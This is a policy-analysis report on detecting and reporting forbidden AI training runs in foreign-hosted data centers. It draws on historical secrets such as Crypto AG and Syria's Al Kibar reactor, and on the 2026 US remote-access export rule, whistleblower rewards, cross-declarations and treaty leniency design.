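The flight records are the part of this case most relevant to data centers, where customs files and power readings would also remain even if a conspiracy's leaders tried to keep it off paper. The leak is less relevant because the CIA's secret involved torture, which troubled some of the agency's own people and left victims whose lawyers could go to court. A forbidden training run leaves no such victims, and the engineers might see it as ordinary work.

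### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it, and the two agencies had machines built with weaknesses that let them read customers' messages. The German service came to fear exposure and sold its share to the CIA in the early 1990s, another case of a partner withdrawing without telling anyone outside the operation.

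Journalists exposed the CIA's Crypto AG operation in February 2020, half a century after the agency bought the company. Their main evidence was an internal CIA history that The Washington Post had obtained, according to Linux Adictos' *The CIA bought Crypto AG, a seller of cryptographic devices*. The history presumably came from an insider, either directly or through someone else.

The Swiss parliament then investigated what the host had known. Its committee reported in November 2020 that the Swiss intelligence service had learned in the autumn of 1993 who was behind the company, and that there had been earlier hints. From 2002 the service could read messages encrypted on the rigged machines, Swissinfo reported. But it did not inform the government until late 2019, according to SecurityWeek, 26 years after it had learned who was behind the company.

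The intelligence service had a reason to keep quiet, because it also received information from the operation. Philippe Bauer, a member of the committee, told reporters that the operation had been a service to Switzerland, especially when Libya was holding Swiss hostages, according to Swissinfo. The law professor Oliver Diggelmann said the affair clearly violated neutrality. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel replied that neutrality was relevant only if the authorities had known. The committee held the government partly responsible because Crypto had exported weak machines for years.

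A developer with a secret model could reward a host in a similar way, by giving its security service access to the model. This reward would not appear in any company's accounts. The Swiss case also suggests that a verification body should not treat the host as a single party, since the minister who signs a declaration may not know what the intelligence service knows.

The comparison is poor in other respects. Crypto's secret was a flaw in a small machine. A few engineers could design the flaw, and customers could not easily detect it. It needed no unusual building or power supply, so it was more like an undeclared run in a declared data center than an undeclared data center. No treaty covered cipher machines, so no inspector asked the Swiss government for a declaration, and Swiss officials could keep quiet without lying to an international body.

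### The reactor at Al Kibar

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert, near the Euphrates, in about 2001. The reactor was of a type suited to making plutonium for nuclear weapons. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Syria had to declare the project to the IAEA but did not. A former director at a Syrian research center says in Al Majalla's *Inside Assad’s nuclear secrets* (2026) that North Korea provided most of the expertise and design, while Syria provided the site, security and infrastructure. Some accounts add that Iran paid for the project, but neither the IAEA nor the US government has established that the three countries had an agreement.

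The Syrians hid it in a canyon and disguised the building's shape with thin outer walls and a false roof. Specialists came for particular tasks without learning what the whole project was, and motorcycle couriers carried the most sensitive papers in sealed envelopes.

Foreign intelligence services took years to identify Syria's reactor. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials dated Syria's nuclear cooperation with North Korea to about 1997. They said they first noticed signs of cooperation around 2001 and had judged by 2003 that it was probably nuclear. In 2005 they learned of a joint project somewhere in eastern Syria. They then found a large building on satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for, because it had no visible cooling system, large power supply or ventilation.

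The proof came from a burglary in March 2007, when agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was out. Makovsky (2012) reports in *The Silent Strike* that they copied about three dozen photographs of the reactor's interior from his computer, some showing North Korean workers. American analysts matched the doors, windows and other details to their satellite images. On September 6, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly before it could start.

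After finding the secret, Israel and the United States did not tell the inspectors right away. Israel said nothing publicly, to leave President Bashar al-Assad what its officials called a "zone of denial," in which he would not feel forced to retaliate. The United States also feared a wider war and waited until April 2008 to go public. By then Syria had blown up the remains of the site, on October 10, 2007, and buried them, so the IAEA never saw the building intact. Israel acknowledged the raid only in 2018.

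The IAEA asked for access in 2008 and faced years of obstruction. In 2011 its board found Syria in violation of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. Syria kept up its denials until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. On July 17, 2026, the new government wrote to the IAEA about another hidden site it had discovered, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). Inspectors had to break down walls to reach the material, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). They confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, mostly in fuel rods. The IAEA also established that the old government had run a plant to make the fuel.

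The host government did eventually report the breach, but only after new leaders had replaced the government that kept it secret. The new leaders had played no part in the breach, so they had nothing to answer for. They also gained from openness, because on September 9 the IAEA board ended the finding of non-compliance, which Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, described as a response to their cooperation.

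Al Kibar is most like a breach in which the host uses the computers for itself, with a foreign partner's help. The reactor was Syria's own project, while in most Gulf data centers the foreign developer would commit the breach and the host might not notice. Inspectors at Al Kibar also had longer-lasting evidence than they would have in a data center. Uranium can still be evidence after 19 years behind a wall, but a developer can erase a model and its logs in an afternoon, possibly after copying the model abroad.

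### Who gave the secrets away

The table gives the time from the start of each arrangement to its first serious exposure.

| Secret | Stayed hidden | Who exposed it | Did a company report it? | What the host government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American money in Swiss banks | Decades, though the IRS knew of the practice | A bank employee, in 2007 | Yes, 80 banks after the offer of 2013 | Protected secrecy, then changed its tax treaty |
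| CIA prisons in Europe | About three years | Officials talking to a reporter, in 2005 | No | Poland denied it for nine years; Romania had its site closed |
| Crypto AG | 50 years | Journalists with an internal CIA history, in 2020 | No | Its intelligence service kept quiet and shared the benefits |
| Al Kibar reactor | About six years | Israeli intelligence, in 2007 | No | Denied it until the regime fell, then a new government opened up |

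Individuals exposed more of these secrets than governments or companies did. Birkenfeld acted against his employer. Priest's sources and whoever leaked the CIA history were probably acting against their agencies' wishes, though their motives are less clear. At Al Kibar, where no insider is known to have talked, a foreign intelligence service stole the proof. Every host gained something from silence (banking business, cash, intelligence or a possible weapon), and none had a comparable reason to report.

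The secrets also came out slowly. Even the shortest-lived one in the table lasted about three years, while a developer in a large data center could finish a forbidden training run within months. Exposure that slow might still lead to penalties, but it would come too late to stop the run.

The Swiss banks behaved differently from the other participants because they faced a credible outside threat and had an offer that would end it. The $780 million fine on UBS had shown that American prosecutors could hurt a Swiss bank, and the offer came at a price most banks could bear. Delay was risky because the program had a deadline and excluded banks already under criminal investigation, such as Credit Suisse, as The Local reported. Pressure alone had made UBS hand over its records, and pressure combined with an offer brought in 80 more banks.

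The other cases lacked at least one of these elements. Nobody outside knew enough to threaten the Swiss intelligence service over Crypto. Romania feared publicity, but nobody had offered it anything for confessing, so it closed the prison and denied everything. Assad's Syria faced a referral to the Security Council, but admitting to a weapons reactor would have humiliated the regime, and nobody had promised it relief in return.

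However, the offer to the banks did not break the secret, because it came six years after Birkenfeld had gone to the authorities. The banks that accepted it could guess how much the Americans had already learned. The Swiss program is therefore much stronger evidence that leniency can bring out more of a secret that has already leaked than that it would produce the first report.

### The secrets that nobody exposed

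All four cases are secrets that came out, so they can't show how often such secrets come out. The same four exposures could have come from five hosted secrets or from five hundred. Grimes's estimates of leak rates had the same weakness.

Al Kibar illustrates the problem on a small scale. Had Assad stayed in power, the world would know about the reactor but probably not about the hidden uranium, and the case would look like a success for foreign intelligence. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) cites the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, as saying that the full extent of the project and of North Korea's role remains unknown. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told reporters that he had no mandate to investigate the North Korean connection further. Crypto AG would also be missing from the list if nobody had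 passed on the CIA's history of the operation.

The known cases make hosted secrets look easier to uncover than they are, because they exclude the hosts and operators best at keeping quiet. They also underrepresent recent secrets, since one that began five years ago has had little time to come out.

Other missing cases would have the opposite effect. A host could privately warn an ally early enough to stop a breach before it became a scandal. The ally would have good reason to protect its source, so historians would have no record of the warning. Planners may also have decided against some secret projects because they didn't trust the host. CIA officers looking for a place to hold prisoners considered uninhabited islands in Lake Kariba, in Zambia. They rejected the idea mainly because poor sanitation could spread fatal diseases there, but Priest reports that they also wondered whether the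 Zambians could keep the secret.

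## What would lead a host or an operator to report a breach?

The strongest pressure on foreign data centers today comes from an American export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Operators must examine their customers more closely or risk losing access to chips, and Washington has threatened countries that let companies evade the rule. An AI agreement would also need a way to get breaches reported, because an operator can examine a customer, drop it and tell nobody. Leniency, rewards, inspections and a secure supply of chips might each prompt reports, though from different parties. The host government is the hardest to persuade, because it has no prosecutor or regulator above it to offer a lower penalty.

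### The American rule on remote access

For years American export controls covered shipping a chip but not using it remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, concluded in 2009 that they did not cover renting out computing power. It repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

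The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of that gap. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. If a data center starts serving such customers after its chips have arrived, the owner or operator needs a license. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products to show online shoppers.

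"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little over 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* implies a similar TPP per chip, equating 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

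An installation of that size draws about 0.76 megawatts, at about a kilowatt for each chip, which is a thirteenth of the size at which satellites reliably detect a data center. The space that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit rented from DayOne could hold about 24 times as many chips. 760 H100s would take more than 19 years to reach 10^26 operations at the speed in Heim and colleagues' example, so an agreement that covered only the largest training runs could ignore customers this small. But the low figure makes the rule simple to apply, because an operator knows how many chips a customer is renting when it signs the contract.

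Linked data centers count together toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes them as sites networked to work as one, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by spreading one customer over four halls on the same network. But a customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them reaching it.

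Data centers that already served such customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." BIS also now requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion." It may restrict imports from them, require more licenses, lower their status in the export control system, or blacklist the people and companies involved.

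### Do the threats encourage reports or concealment?

The 90-day window resembles the American offer to Swiss banks, since it combines a deadline with a threat and a way out. An operator that applies for a license has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, so the application is a kind of report. But the Swiss banks received protection from prosecution for past conduct, whereas a license covers only future service. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind had been legal. An operator that applies could therefore be giving BIS evidence against itself.

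An operator could also feel misled. In May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance telling genuine data center operators that they did not have to stop what they were doing if their business otherwise followed the rules. An operator that relied on this guidance has a good defense, but its lawyers would probably still advise against volunteering its records.

The operator can more easily drop its Chinese customers before February 17, so that it needs no license and discloses nothing. DayOne similarly dropped its tenant with no public sign of a report to the authorities. Early figures are consistent with operators doing this. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many operators have applied for licenses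 instead.

For the host government, the calculation is different. Let L be what it would lose if Washington discovered evasion on its territory, T what it would lose by reporting the evasion itself, including investment, and p the chance that Washington finds out anyway. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

p > T / L

Suppose the host would lose 100 if the breach were exposed (L) and 20 if it reported the breach itself (T). It should then report once it expects more than a 20 percent chance of exposure. Doubling L to 200 lowers this threshold to 10 percent, so harsher threats encourage reporting, but only if T stays the same. If T also doubles, the threshold remains 20 percent, and the host has no more reason to report than before but twice as much reason to spend money on concealment.

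The word "tolerate" implies that a host has less to fear if it acts against evasion, which would keep T low, but Singapore's experience suggests otherwise. Its police had been investigating server shipments since early 2025, yet Singapore is one of the five countries that now need licenses. BIS may have been responding to the volume of chips that pass through Singapore rather than to its police's conduct. Even so, officials elsewhere could conclude that finding diverted chips leads to new restrictions. Malaysia quickly told its data centers to comply, so the threat did produce obedience, which is useful but gives investigators no new information.

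Industry also has complaints about the rule. Morrison Foerster suggests contesting the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites before the comment period closes on January 19, 2027. Companies with several sites may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also binds a company that holds the chips but had no part in the original sale, and it applies no matter how small the American share of a machine is. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS (2026) acknowledged when it announced it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

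An AI agreement would also lose possible witnesses if Chinese developers trained their models at home. A developer that trained in Inner Mongolia instead of Malaysia, for example, would have no foreign operator or foreign government that could report a breach. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and use foreign data centers only to run their models. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China.

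### Leniency for operators

An AI agreement could offer operators immunity for past conduct in return for evidence, which the 90-day window does not. This would mostly influence companies with business outside the host country, such as Microsoft and AWS in the Gulf or the cloud firms in Malaysia. It would do little at a site like Stargate UAE, where the developer is also due to operate the computers, or in data halls that a state company runs for its own government.

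The immunity would have to cover the failure to ask questions as well as the breach. An operator usually comes to suspect a customer gradually, and by the time it is sure, it may have ignored warning signs for months. If it could still be penalized for neglecting its checks, the operator would be safer not finding out. But immunity for every kind of neglect would remove the reason to check. A sliding scale would be a reasonable compromise, with full immunity for an operator that reports within a month of the first warning sign and a reduction in the penalty that shrinks with each month of delay after that. The operator's logs would show when the customer's use of the machines should have raised suspicion.

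Landlords need legal protection to report suspected breaches, because a landlord that notices odd power readings can't know whether its tenant has broken any rule, and the tenant might sue over a false accusation. American banks that report suspicious payments are legally protected from lawsuits by the customers concerned. Members of an agreement could give landlords and operators the same protection for reports made in good faith, and could forbid lenders to call in a loan because of a report.

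Immunity alone would not give an operator that depends on one developer enough reason to report a breach. The agreement would also have to replace some of the income the operator would lose by reporting, for example by letting it keep the customer's deposit and rent out the machines again as soon as inspectors had copied the logs.

### Rewards for employees

Individuals exposed more of the older hosted secrets than companies did, and Congress has come close to paying people who report illegal chip exports. The proposed Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a reward program at BIS. Its supporters include the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House's China committee (Rep. Tom Kean's office, *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips*, 2025). An amended version reached the Senate floor on May 20, 2026 (Congress.wiki, 2026), and two days later Sen. Mark Warner's office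 announced that it had passed unanimously (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

The House has been slower. CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists a committee's approval on April 22 as the last action on the House version. whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described the Senate's bill as pending in the House in June. If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Nvidia scandal may have improved the bill's chances, since lawmakers were considering new limits on chip sales in early December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

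A bill would give informants 10 to 30 percent of any fine above $1 million that the government collected because of their information, and foreigners could qualify, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The reward on the $140 million penalty that an exporter paid in July 2025 would have been $14 million to $42 million. The bill's sponsors copied the design from the reward program of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. That program has helped to produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief*.

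Such a law would help with barred customers and smuggled chips, but not with a forbidden training run on chips that an American company had exported legally. The reward also comes out of a fine, so the informant gets nothing if the US government can't collect it, as would often happen with a foreign state company. An informant who suffered retaliation could sue the employer, but that would do little for an engineer the host has jailed. An AI agreement would need its own reward fund, which members would have to pay into in advance.

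Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such a program might run. They first estimate how many people could talk, using the published contributor lists for large models. OpenAI listed 287 people for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. At the leak rate that Grimes estimated for the FBI case, a secret known to 287 people would have a 7 percent chance of leaking within a year, and one known to 1,254 people would have a 26 percent chance. A developer planning a breach would tell far fewer people. AI systems also do a growing share of the engineering, which reduces the number of people who need to know. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone would then have to remove that behavior before a breach, and that person could talk.

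Most people who contribute to a training run would not know whether their managers had declared it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose showing employees the parts of a declaration that concern their own work and asking whether those parts are true. Employees would read them on a computer supervised by representatives of both sides, neither of whom could see the screen. Possible informants about an undeclared data center include construction workers, maintenance staff, security guards, purchasing clerks and the suppliers of chips and electricity. Many of these people would live in the host country and have no tie to the developer.

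Employees would also need a safe way to talk. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted messages don't protect someone whose office has cameras or whose computer the employer controls. They suggest that states send relevant employees in turn to a building guarded by the verification body, with every visit lasting the same time, so that nobody can tell who reported something. Scher and Thiergart favor interviews in neutral places, and asylum for those who report. They think governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programs in less than a year.

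Both studies assume a state hiding its own AI program from other states with its companies' cooperation. A hosted data center has a more international workforce. Foreigners make up most of the UAE's workers, and the engineers who maintain a Gulf data center may come from India, the Philippines, Britain or the United States.

The host has more power over foreign employees than their own governments do, but only while they are in the country. It can jail them, which is a strong deterrent, or cancel their visas. Expelled employees lose their jobs but can then talk freely, because the host can no longer reach them. An agreement could therefore let the verification body interview foreign staff during home leave or after their contracts end, and set no early deadline for claiming a reward. The information might then arrive a year or two late, after a training run had finished but while the developer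 was still using the model. A citizen of the host country has a harder choice, because leaving for good may mean leaving behind parents and property. Asylum would have to include close relatives, and the country offering it should not depend on the host's money.

To discourage false reports, Baker and colleagues would pay only after the verification body had independently confirmed the allegation. An employee would therefore take the risk of reporting before knowing whether they would be paid.

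### Two governments declare the same data center

Employees decide whether to come forward, but an agreement can require governments to send information regularly. It could require the host to declare every large data center on its territory, with the operators and the number of chips, and the developer's home government to declare all the computing its companies used abroad. Each would report without seeing the other's figures, and the verification body would compare them. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar when they match one country's record of exporting nuclear material with another's record of receiving it.

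Suppliers are a third source, because they know what they have sold. The table shows how the comparison might work for four invented sites, each with one foreign developer as its customer.

| Site | Host's figure | Home government's figure | Suppliers' figure | What inspectors would ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 chips | 40,000 chips | 40,000 chips | Nothing |
| B | 60,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | Who uses the other 20,000? |
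| C | Not declared | 20,000 | 20,000 | Why did the host leave the site out? |
| D | 30,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | Where did 20,000 chips go? |

Site B might involve a developer that is hiding part of its computing from its own government, a second customer, or the host itself. Site C would be an undeclared data center. At site D, chips have gone missing between the supplier and the data center, as American investigators suspect happened with Megaspeed. The method would also help with a developer that exceeds a total limit by renting from many operators, because its home government could add up figures that no single operator has in full.

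Double declaration, in which two governments separately declare the same site, gives both a reason to report accurately without having to accuse anyone. A host that would never report a powerful developer might still fill in its form accurately, since a false figure could embarrass it when the other government's form arrived. To hide a site, both governments would have to agree on the same lie, and agree again if either government changed.

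The two governments' chip counts are useful only if they come from different sources. If both governments ask the developer, the verification body receives the same number twice. The host should take its count from customs files and electricity readings, and the home government should take its count from the developer's accounts. The counts would often differ even when everyone reported honestly, because chips spend weeks in transit and some customers sublet what they rent, so inspectors would have to decide how large a gap justified a visit. Chip counts also would not reveal a forbidden training run on declared machines unless the home government declared what its developers use the machines for and the operator supplied records of use.

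The monthly reports that American companies send Washington under the November rule could become part of such a system, since they cover chips going to five host countries. No other government currently has a right to see them.

### Inspectors and chips that reveal their location

Baker and colleagues treat inspections and suppliers' records as supplementary checks, which can't settle any question on their own. Inspectors have to know where to go, and satellites and public documents may miss a well-hidden site. Suppliers' records help because a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips, and most of the companies that make them are outside the host country. Hiding a site can also create new witnesses. A state that built a data center underwater to escape satellites would have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and any of that company's staff could reveal the site.

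Scher and Thiergart give inspections a larger role because they expect access to buildings to make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. Operators would register every AI chip, inspectors would count a random sample, and cameras would record any chips leaving the halls. They think governments could start this within about a year. New chips would be easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

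Regular visits hide which inspections follow a tip. They also make it harder to claim ignorance, since an operator that has signed an inspector's chip count can't later say it didn't know how many machines it housed. But the host can deny inspectors visas or entry to the site. An agreement could require hosts to issue inspectors multi-year visas in advance, so that turning one away at the airport would be visible.

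Location checks would make some reports unnecessary. In the simplest design, servers around the world send a signal to the chip and estimate its rough position from how long the answer takes. Each chip would sign its answer with a secret key stored inside it, so if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought in late 2024 that a version secure enough to resist a capable state was at least two years away. Once such checks work, an operator gains little from keeping quiet about chips that have left for China, because the verification body will notice anyway. The checks would not detect a forbidden model being trained on chips that stay where they are.

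Congress is considering a weaker version. Under the Chip Security Act, which negotiators may add to the annual defense bill this month, exported AI chips would need a security mechanism within a year of the law taking effect. The Commerce Department could choose location checks or settle for periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a company could move incriminating machines out before the auditors arrived. Rehman isn't a lawyer and read the version that a House committee passed in March, but the objection is sound whatever the final wording, because a smuggler that knows the date of an audit only needs to borrow chips for the day.

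### An operator from a rival country

An operator is most likely to report a breach if its own government wants to know about it, as the US government would if an American cloud company caught a Chinese developer breaking an agreement. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that smaller countries could rely on US intelligence agencies to check on China, and on Chinese agencies to check on the United States, because each country has its own reasons to catch the other.

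Few developers would freely accept such an arrangement. They would worry that the operator's staff might steal their models, a risk that encryption inside the chips would reduce but not remove. The operator's government could also order the operator to invent a breach, or to interrupt the service during a dispute. The verification body therefore could not rely on the operator's report alone and would have to treat it as a reason to inspect.

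American policy now makes it harder for operators from a rival country to serve as witnesses to a breach. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies wherever they are, so a Chinese operator could hardly offer an American developer a competitive data center abroad. Since November 19, an American operator abroad has also needed a license to serve a Chinese developer above the 760-chip threshold. BIS will decide on applications case by case, so it could grant licenses to operators that agree to give the verification body their usage records, which could provide evidence of a breach.

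A less intrusive role for the rival country may be more realistic. A Chinese company could read the power meters at an American developer's site in Malaysia without having access to the machines. Or the verification body could use interviewers from third countries, which Baker and colleagues suggest as a compromise between a neutral organization and one run by a rival.

### Who can be lenient with a state?

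Leniency works with companies because the same authority that could punish them can promise not to. A host government faces no such authority. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China, whose developers matter most, can each veto them. Other states can punish a host, as Washington has threatened to do, but one government's promise of leniency doesn't bind the others.

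A treaty could replace the missing authority with promises that its members make in advance. Such a clause might contain the following terms:

- A host that reports a breach within 30 days of learning of it, and keeps the machines and logs in place, has complied with the agreement, even if its officials had supervised the site badly.
- Members that export chips will keep supplying that host on the same terms for several years and will not cite the reported breach as a reason for new restrictions.
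- The verification body pays the host part of the rent and tax it loses, out of the penalty on the developer or, until the developer pays, out of a common fund.
- If the developer's government retaliates against the host, the retaliation is itself a breach.

The promise of chips is probably the most valuable incentive, because Malaysia's investment boom, for example, would be worth little without chips to put in the data centers. The US government has already used chip access to reward the UAE. In the earlier calculation, if a clause reduced what a host loses by reporting from 20 to 5, the host would benefit from reporting once it saw a 5 percent chance of exposure, instead of 20 percent.

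The IAEA board's decision to end its finding against Syria is a weak precedent for forgiving a state, because the government that reported the uranium was not the one that had hidden it.

The clause would tempt some host governments to profit twice, by taking a developer's money to allow a forbidden run and then reporting it on the last day of the month to collect the compensation. Members could require the host to give up whatever it earned from the breach and limit each host to one use of the clause in ten years, but a host that had used it would then have less reason to report another breach during that period.

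It is also hard to establish when a state learned something, because an intelligence service may know long before the ministers do, as in the Crypto AG case. If the 30 days began when any official found out, a minister who had just discovered the secret would already be too late to report it and would do better to keep it hidden. If they began only when the minister found out, intelligence services would have a reason to keep ministers uninformed. One solution is to give a new government, or a minister who discovers an old secret, a fresh 30 days, provided that the host names the officials who knew.

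The United States would have to give up some freedom to decide who gets its chips, but current policy is moving toward more discretion. The November rule leaves the Commerce Department free to choose among penalties and to judge which countries tolerate evasion. A government that values this flexibility in its contest with China would be reluctant to promise chips to a host that had just admitted to serving a Chinese developer. It might agree if the promise covered only chips supervised by the verification body, because those would be harder to divert.

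No clause could protect a host from every form of retaliation by a powerful partner. If the UAE reported an American developer, Washington could delay a shipment of interceptors or share warnings of Iranian attacks more slowly, and nobody could prove the connection. If the host expected to lose 40 from such retaliation, its loss from reporting would rise from 5 to 45, and it would report only if it thought exposure was almost as likely as not.
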